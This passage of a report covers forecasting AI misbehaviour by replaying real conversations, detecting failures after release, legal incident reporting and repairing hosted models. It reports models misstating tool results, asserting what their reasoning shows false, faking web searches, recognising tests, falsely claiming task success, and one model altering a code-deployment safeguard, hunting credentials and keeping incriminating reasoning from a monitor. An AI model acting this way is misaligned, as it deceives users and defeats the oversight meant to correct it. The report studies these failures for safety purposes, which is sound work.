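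Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The GPT-5.4 results include both good and bad forecasts:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
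|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, misstatements about tools roughly tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A developer who had assumed that the new model would behave like the old one would not have expected it.

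Across all 20 categories, however, that assumption worked about as well as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66 per cent of the time.

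They give two reasons. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so there was often little change to predict. The simulation also had a fairly constant bias. It estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The simulation predicted better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Its success with large changes is encouraging because those matter most, but a developer does not know before release which categories will change.

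The simulation's estimates of the rates were also more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

### The worst miss and its cause

The last row of the table covers what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For the hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the real number 3,520. Assuming no change from the previous model would have produced a forecast of 1,100, which is still too low but much closer.

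To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in these conversations with its replies in the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked.

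The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since corrected this. The two sources of error can partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was accurate.

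OpenAI expects improving the environment to be easier than improving forecasts of what users will ask. That seems reasonable for these releases, which were similar products a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. They also found that misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models in the typical category. OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A single forecast rate can be right on average but wrong in a given week.

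### Conversations left out and failures too rare to find

The main study, by Williams and colleagues, covered only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, the enterprise version of ChatGPT, the coding product Codex, and the API through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A business that uses the API to process medical records therefore can't assume that a rate measured on ordinary chats applies to its use.

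The sample size limits how rare a failure the simulation can detect within the traffic it covers. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replays, with a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. The hypothetical chatbot would produce 50 such failures a day. Larger samples would lower the limit, but even a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

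Detecting a new kind of failure is harder than counting a known one, because nobody has written a grading procedure for it. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release and found no new kinds of failure. They had assumed that the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. On those assumptions, they could rule out new kinds that occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. The audit could still miss a kind that occurred once in 100,000 replies, because it would appear only about seven times in the audited conversations. The hypothetical chatbot would produce that failure 100 times a day.

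Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is the evidence that the audit works, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the check.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when it is being tested. This can make estimates of failure rates unreliable because the model may behave differently in tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of its tests and never fails in those, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 requests. It would fail about once in 100,000 tests. If it rarely mistook real use for a test, it would fail about 100 times as often after release.

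To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and had it label each as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of the real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of the replayed ones. Judging by its reasoning, it appeared to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

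A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for signs that it was aware of being tested. It mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from tests designed to elicit misconduct, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how its work would be graded or supervised appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from those tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

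These results support using replayed conversations rather than artificial tests to estimate everyday failure rates. They don't show how much GPT-5.2's awareness changed its failure rate, and searching a model's written reasoning can reveal only the awareness it puts into words.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

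*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a hundred replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but would rarely be enough to show that a new model is twice as safe as the last one. The public conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people had written them well before the model existed.

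Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to AI agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. Such conversations are a poor basis for forecasting what a model will do during hours of work with tools.

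Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader decide whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for misleading conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that a model's behavior in ordinary chats may be informative about its behavior in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. The similarity between the rankings doesn't show which explanation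 is right. Without production data from the other companies, nobody can check how well the WildChat ranking predicts failure rates in use.

### Replaying the work of a coding agent

Agents create a practical problem for deployment simulation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, send messages or contact other computers. An unreleased model with access to the real tools could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. If simulated tools respond unrealistically, the agent may notice or act differently than it would after release.

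Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. The imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

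OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of forbidden content by replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations, and cautioned that the traffic and its own processing change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra (0.063 per cent) and 73 tasks with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135 per cent). Serious misbehaviour meant something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live, then tried to deploy the code.

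The comparison suggests that Astra is safer than Sol in this kind of work, but its failure rate may not have halved. OpenAI's monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

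Evaluation awareness was also higher than in the earlier study. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The last comparison isn't exact because several models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Excluding those tasks helps, but it can't rule out awareness that the models did not express. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found expressed awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned.

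OpenAI treats the replayed coding tasks as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the model for different work.

### Common failures and rare ones

A developer worried about one known danger can use extrapolation to estimate how the risk grows from a thousand attempts to a hundred thousand. Replaying ordinary users' conversations can show what those users will encounter, and may also reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. The published checks of both methods come from the companies that developed them and mostly concern those companies' own models.

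A combination might lower the detection limit. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which failure is likely, then correcting for the skewed sample. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, but only in a recognisable group that makes up one conversation in 1,000. The failure rate within that group is one in 10,000, so a million replays from it would produce about 100 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would then give the overall rate. Identifying the right group is difficult, and if the failure also occurs elsewhere, or depends on a tool that no past user had, the corrected estimate will be too low.

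Even a rough forecast can help with common misbehaviour in familiar use. If a developer expects 16 cases per 100,000 replies but allows for the true rate being up to five times higher or lower, the hypothetical chatbot would produce between about 320 and 8,000 cases a day. The developer can then decide whether that is acceptable and how many people it needs to handle complaints. The developer can't make a similar calculation for a catastrophic act that has never appeared in its data, because neither method has been shown to estimate such a rate. Past chats would also provide little evidence about a model that has just gained the ability to spend a company's money.

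## How failures are noticed after release, and which are missed

Forecasts made before release leave out failures that are very rare or depend on something new, so developers have to find many of these after release. If a chatbot tells a parent to give a child twice the safe dose of a common medicine, the developer might never learn of the mistake, or might learn of it from its own monitoring software, the parent, a business that built the chatbot into its app, an outside researcher or the news.

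### Automated monitoring

Monitoring software can check far more conversations than people could read. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen requests and replies while the model is running, slower and more thorough ones examine whatever is flagged, and other programs periodically search the stored logs for problems the live checks missed. The live classifiers check for harmful content or breaches of the developer's policies, so they may miss a wrong drug dose in a polite, well-written reply.

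Automated monitoring can miss many failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls to a service failed within an hour. This is a sensible way to detect an outage, but a wrong answer delivered normally doesn't count as a failed call. Even if the monitor could count wrong answers, the hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day would have to give almost 17,000 in an hour to trigger the alarm.

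Chen and colleagues also studied the most severe incidents in detail. In 14.5 per cent of these, the service returned bad output, or its content filter malfunctioned, without any error message. Users often had to report these problems. Most of the other severe incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, so Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since. The records also contain only incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers went unnoticed.

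Making a monitor more sensitive creates more work for the people who check its alarms. A classifier that caught nine of the hypothetical chatbot's ten daily failures and wrongly flagged one good reply in 1,000 would flag about 10,000 replies a day, of which nine would be real failures. At a minute per reply, checking them all would take 21 full-time staff. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warned of this overload and of the possibility that skilled attackers or advanced models might evade standard monitoring.

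Some tools look for patterns that nobody has defined in advance. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of Clio, which looks for "unknown unknowns" in how people use Anthropic's Claude models. But a developer can search only the data it holds. Privacy rules and promises to customers limit what it keeps. If it publishes a model for others to run on their own computers, it usually sees none of the conversations.

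### Users and the businesses that serve them

Users can see what happened after the chatbot replied, which the developer usually can't. But a parent who asks about a child's medicine dose probably doesn't know the right one, and if the child gets sicker, the parent may blame the original illness. Even a user who spots the mistake may ask again or look elsewhere without reporting it.

Reports from people can also be harder to act on. At Microsoft, 14.3 per cent of generative-AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with 9.3 per cent of those detected by monitors. An automated alarm often identifies the service that failed, while a customer can describe only the symptom.

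A business that builds on the model may be better placed to notice failures. A pharmacy could compare the chatbot's doses with its own prescription records. But the pharmacy may not know whether an error came from the model, its own instructions or a document the model read. If rewording the instructions removes the error, the pharmacy might never tell the developer, leaving other businesses to meet the same failure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that evidence of an incident may be held by partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of other applications, so no single organisation can see all of it.

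### Public incident databases

Public databases collect failures that were reported in the news or submitted by someone. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 entries from one of them, the AI Incident Database, covering 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest.

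Internal monitoring may catch more than 5 per cent of failures because, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, a company that finds and repairs a failure quietly may never appear in the database. They report that 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. Part of that gap comes from their method, which used the way an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring.

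According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases that rely on news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widely spread harms. For example, such a database may include an overdose that leads to a lawsuit but will probably miss a thousand slightly wrong doses that cause no obvious injury.

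One entry can also represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, so almost all of the estimated total came from the other six, which described safety tests or summarised the experiences of many users. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots became more dangerous.

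Near misses are even less likely to leave a record. The parent might notice that the dose looks high, check the packet and give the right amount. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this.

### Outside researchers and coordinated disclosure

Researchers search for failures deliberately, so they can find some that ordinary users would never trigger or recognise. In software security, they usually report what they find through coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

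1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The company reproduces the flaw and works on a patch, while the researcher keeps the details secret for an agreed period, often 90 days.
3. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
4. The companies release their patches and publish a description of the flaw, usually with a reference number that everyone can use.

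The secrecy gives users some protection until a patch is ready, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report.

This procedure works best when a flaw is easy to reproduce. If a malformed image crashes a browser, the same image will usually crash another copy of the same version. But a chatbot might give the wrong dose only once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who tried the researcher's prompt 100 times would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A useful report therefore has to include the number of failures, the number of attempts, and the model and settings the researcher used.

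Many existing forms for reporting AI flaws don't collect enough detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, but only two of the forms included that question. The forms had between seven and 53 questions.

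Researchers also have trouble finding the right reporting channel. Many of those consulted didn't know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the rules on what each channel accepts can be confusing. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

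One flaw can affect models from several companies. For example, a prompt that gets round one chatbot's safeguards may also work on competitors' chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of flaws with competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know has to contact each one.

Researchers may also lack legal protection. Testing a model's safeguards can break the provider's terms of use, and Longpre and colleagues consider a "safe harbor" for people who test in good faith essential. Some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one to attach to a report may be committing a crime, and few of the reporting systems explain what to do instead.

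FLARE-AI is an attempt by Longpre and colleagues to solve several of these problems with a single reporting form. It has six required questions and can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, whether or not they have caused harm, as Longpre and others proposed in 2025. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, but its designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers.

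### Errors that nobody recognises

All of these routes depend on somebody recognising that the system has failed. A browser crash is easy to recognise because the program stops working, but a chatbot's failure can look exactly like a success. It may recommend the wrong dose with a sensible explanation, or write faulty code that runs correctly until an attacker finds the weakness. Critics of fixing failures after release conclude that it can't work for undetected errors, however quickly the developer can issue a patch.

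Some experiments suggest that such errors get past checks. In the customer-service study described earlier, AI agents often claimed success on tasks they had failed. A real customer who believed such a message might not complain until reaching the airport. Review by another model doesn't always help, as the beam problems showed. The customer-service study used simulated customers and the beam study had very few cases, so neither can show how often real people miss errors.

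A slight bias is even harder to spot because every individual answer may be defensible. Suppose a chatbot recommends hiring 50 per cent of applicants from one group and 49 per cent of equally qualified applicants from another. No applicant or employer could detect the bias from a single recommendation. A tester would need to compare about 40,000 recommendations for each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If employers used the chatbot for 50,000 applicants a day from the second group, about 500 of them would miss out on a recommendation each day because of the bias.

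In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.4 sometimes presented as true something that its own reasoning indicated was false. At the rate measured in real use, the hypothetical chatbot would do this about 32,000 times a day. OpenAI's grader could find these cases by comparing the model's answers with its private reasoning, which users generally can't see in full. If a model deliberately kept the evidence out of its reasoning too, this comparison would no longer reveal them.

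Horizon, the Post Office accounting system, shows how long people can trust wrong outputs despite complaints. Branch managers were prosecuted over its false shortfalls from 1999 to 2015. The managers could see that the figures were wrong, but each knew mainly about one branch. The Post Office could have compared complaints from all of them, but it treated the shortfalls as theft or carelessness. Convictions then seemed to confirm that the software was right.

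A defender of repairing failures after release could reply that Horizon's main problem was how the Post Office handled complaints. Independent investigators might have found the fault much sooner. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer examine complaints, but it doesn't help when a failure produces none.

Testing before release can also miss errors that go undetected in use, because a grader that can't recognise a wrong dose will pass it at either stage. The aviation approach has an advantage only where engineers can specify the correct behaviour and verify it by a different method.

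### Why a fall in reports can mislead

Developers may be tempted to judge a repair by whether complaints fall. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents combines the amount of use, the frequency of harm and the likelihood that somebody reports it. For a chatbot, the relation is:

**reports = requests × failure rate × share of failures reported**

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot fails once in 10,000 requests, or 30,000 times a month. If users report 2 per cent of the failures, the developer receives 600 reports. The next month it receives 450. If users still report 2 per cent, failures have fallen by a quarter, to 22,500. But if they report 1.5 per cent, the number of failures has not changed, and if they report 1 per cent, it has risen to 45,000.

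The share of failures that get reported can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Users may stop reporting because they never get a reply, or because the developer has moved the reporting button. The share can also rise when reporting is encouraged. The AI Incident Database publishes a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which should improve its coverage but could also make AI appear to be getting more dangerous.

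A repair can lower the share of failures that users report. Suppose 10,000 of the chatbot's 30,000 monthly failures are obvious and the other 20,000 are subtle, so users are less likely to recognise them. Users report 5.5 per cent of the obvious failures (550) and 0.25 per cent of the subtle ones (50). If the developer then removes every obvious failure, reports fall by 92 per cent, from 600 to 50, while failures fall by only a third.

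Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately and following their trends, since a constant reporting bias affects each period equally. This is better than counting reports alone, but it doesn't solve this problem because the bias changes when the developer makes the repair.

### What random audits can add

A developer can estimate how many failures go unreported by having experts check a random sample of replies. In the example, an audit of 100,000 replies would find about ten failures on average, if the experts recognised every one. If it found exactly ten, the developer could estimate with 95 per cent confidence that the month's 300 million replies contained between 14,000 and 55,000 failures. The 600 reports would then represent between 1.1 and 4.2 per cent of those failures.

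This estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend on users' willingness to complain. At one minute per reply, the audit would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the failure occurred only once in a million requests, the same audit would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no examples of it.

The audit also misses failures that the people or programs doing the checking don't recognise. Suppose they recognise every obvious failure but only one subtle failure in ten. The developer would estimate about 12,000 failures a month before the repair described above and 2,000 after it. This would suggest that failures had fallen by 83 per cent, when the true figure was 33 per cent.

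Auditors can notice more failures if they have information that the user lacked. They can look up a medicine in a reference book, run code against new tests, or find out months later whether advice worked. The developer can also plant known errors among the replies to measure how many the auditors catch, but the detection rate may be very different for kinds of errors that nobody has thought of.

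### What developers must report to governments

Some laws now require developers to tell a public authority about the most serious failures:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities |
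| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour report if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, plus an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |

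The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so few reports are likely under the first row before then. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that adds specific deadlines. Under the version published in July 2025, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, is five days.

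California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Only such deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

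Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the threshold for catastrophe as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The chatbot's wrong dose would probably not meet either state's definition, even if it killed the child. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms that an inaccurate answer or a complaint doesn't automatically qualify. In the EU, a death can count as a serious incident, but the duty to report it depends on the kind of system or model involved.

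The law also requires New York's new office to set up a mechanism for the public to submit reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public often won't know either of these things. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026.

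These reports may not reach other companies whose models have the same flaw. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state requires public disclosure. More than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security.

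The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. A developer therefore can't wait for a complete investigation before reporting, but the 72 hours never begin if a model successfully deceives the developer.

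## How a released model is repaired

Once a developer knows about a failure, it still has to stop the failure from happening again. Software companies have a well-practised way of doing this. Programmers reproduce the failure reliably, change the code that causes it, and run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work. The company then distributes the patch, and customers install it. To repair the browser that crashes on a malformed image, for example, programmers would add the missing check, then make sure that the malformed image no longer causes a crash and that ordinary images still load.

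A language model is harder to repair this way, and even ordinary software has a mixed record.

### The record of software patching

How much safer a patch makes a program depends on how many other flaws the program has. Suppose attackers are equally likely to find any flaw. If there are 500, fixing 100 removes a fifth of what they could find. If there are 10,000, fixing 100 removes only 1 per cent, and an attacker will probably find a flaw that nobody has reported.

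In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found no substantial improvement in software from years of finding and patching security flaws. From the available data, Rescorla couldn't rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment estimated that the flaws in the OpenBSD operating system were running out. When Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data in 2006, they found that the decline began later in the system's life and was slower than first estimated. So patching seems to reduce the number of flaws in at least one program, but slowly. The rate at which people find flaws also depends on how hard they look, so a constant rate could hide some improvement.

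A patch is clearly worth having if attackers are already using the flaw, but it must arrive quickly. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that the attacks began before the patch was released, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes as routine. The average doesn't show that attackers reach most flaws before a patch is released, because it covers only flaws that were attacked, and a few attacks that started months before a patch can pull it down.

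Customers then add their own delay. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes a Verizon study of how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with critical flaws that the US government lists as under attack. In 2025, the organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, so the heavier workload may explain some of the delay.

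Distributing patches faster would help, but a faulty patch would spread just as fast. In July 2024, one update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million systems. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* uses this case as a warning about updates to AI models. A company can limit the danger by updating a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had stopped its update after it reached 1 per cent of those systems, only 85,000 would have crashed. However, updating in stages also makes most customers wait longer for a patch that works.

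### Repairs for a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API. The developer can change the model without asking anyone to install anything, which avoids most of the delay that Verizon measured. The developer can also limit the damage before repairing the model.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues adapted NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents into a four-phase framework for responding to failures in released models. In preparation, the developer decides which warning signs will lead to action, who may order it, and what customers will use if the service stops. Monitoring and analysis should reveal an incident and establish how serious it is. Execution means applying a restriction or repair and telling the people affected. In recovery and follow-up, the developer restores normal service once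 it is safe, looks for the cause, and uses what it learned to prepare for the next incident.

The main options range roughly from quick, limited measures to slow or drastic ones. The speeds for a prompt change and a rollback come from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, described below. The others are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared.

| Repair | Speed | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
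| Restrict users or features | Minutes to hours | Chosen accounts, functions or topics |
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Every product that uses that prompt |
| Add or retrain a filter | Hours for a simple rule, days for a trained classifier | Requests or replies that the filter recognises |
| Roll back | About a day | Everything that changed since the earlier version |
| Retrain | Weeks or longer | Potentially everything the model does |
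| Shut down | Minutes once somebody decides | Every user |

If the chatbot has been giving parents wrong doses, the developer could stop it from answering any questions about children's medicines. O'Brien and colleagues list many other restrictions, including blocking particular accounts, limiting how many prompts a user may send in an hour, and cutting off the model's access to tools. In one of their imagined cases, a company raises its hourly limit and customers discover they can build much more capable agents, some of which are used to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for several months while it tracks down the culprits, exempting only approved customers such as emergency services. Other customers who have done nothing wrong also lose the higher limit.

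The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer could add a sentence telling the model to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. This is quick because the model stays the same, but a model doesn't follow its instructions every time. The new instruction may also make it too cautious about harmless questions, such as where to store the medicine. And if a pharmacy reaches the model through the API and has written its own prompt, the change would not protect the pharmacy's customers.

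Like live monitoring, a filter screens requests and replies, but it also blocks what it flags. The developer can retrain it without changing the answers it lets through. But a filter that catches more dangerous replies will usually block more good ones too. If it wrongly blocked one in 10,000 good replies, the hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day would withhold about 1,000 good answers daily.

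Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version didn't have the fault and the developer has kept it in working order. It also undoes every improvement made since that version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the lack of a way to roll back among the weaknesses that can delay detection of an incident or make the incident worse.

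Of these repairs, only retraining can correct what the model has learned. The developer prepares examples of better answers, or changes how it rewards answers in training, and then has to test the result. A change meant to fix answers about medicine doses may also affect the model's cooking advice, so the developer can't assume that the new version will pass every test the old one passed.

If nothing else works quickly enough, the developer can withdraw the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products had come to depend on either model in that time. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of applications could break them all, and in some industries that could kill people. The developer would also lose customers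 to less careful competitors. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want fallbacks ready in advance, such as a less capable model or human staff.

A developer can combine these measures. It might block questions about children's medicines on the first day, retrain the model over the next month, and lift the block once the new version passes its tests. The block protects users during that month, but many parents who would have received a correct answer get none.

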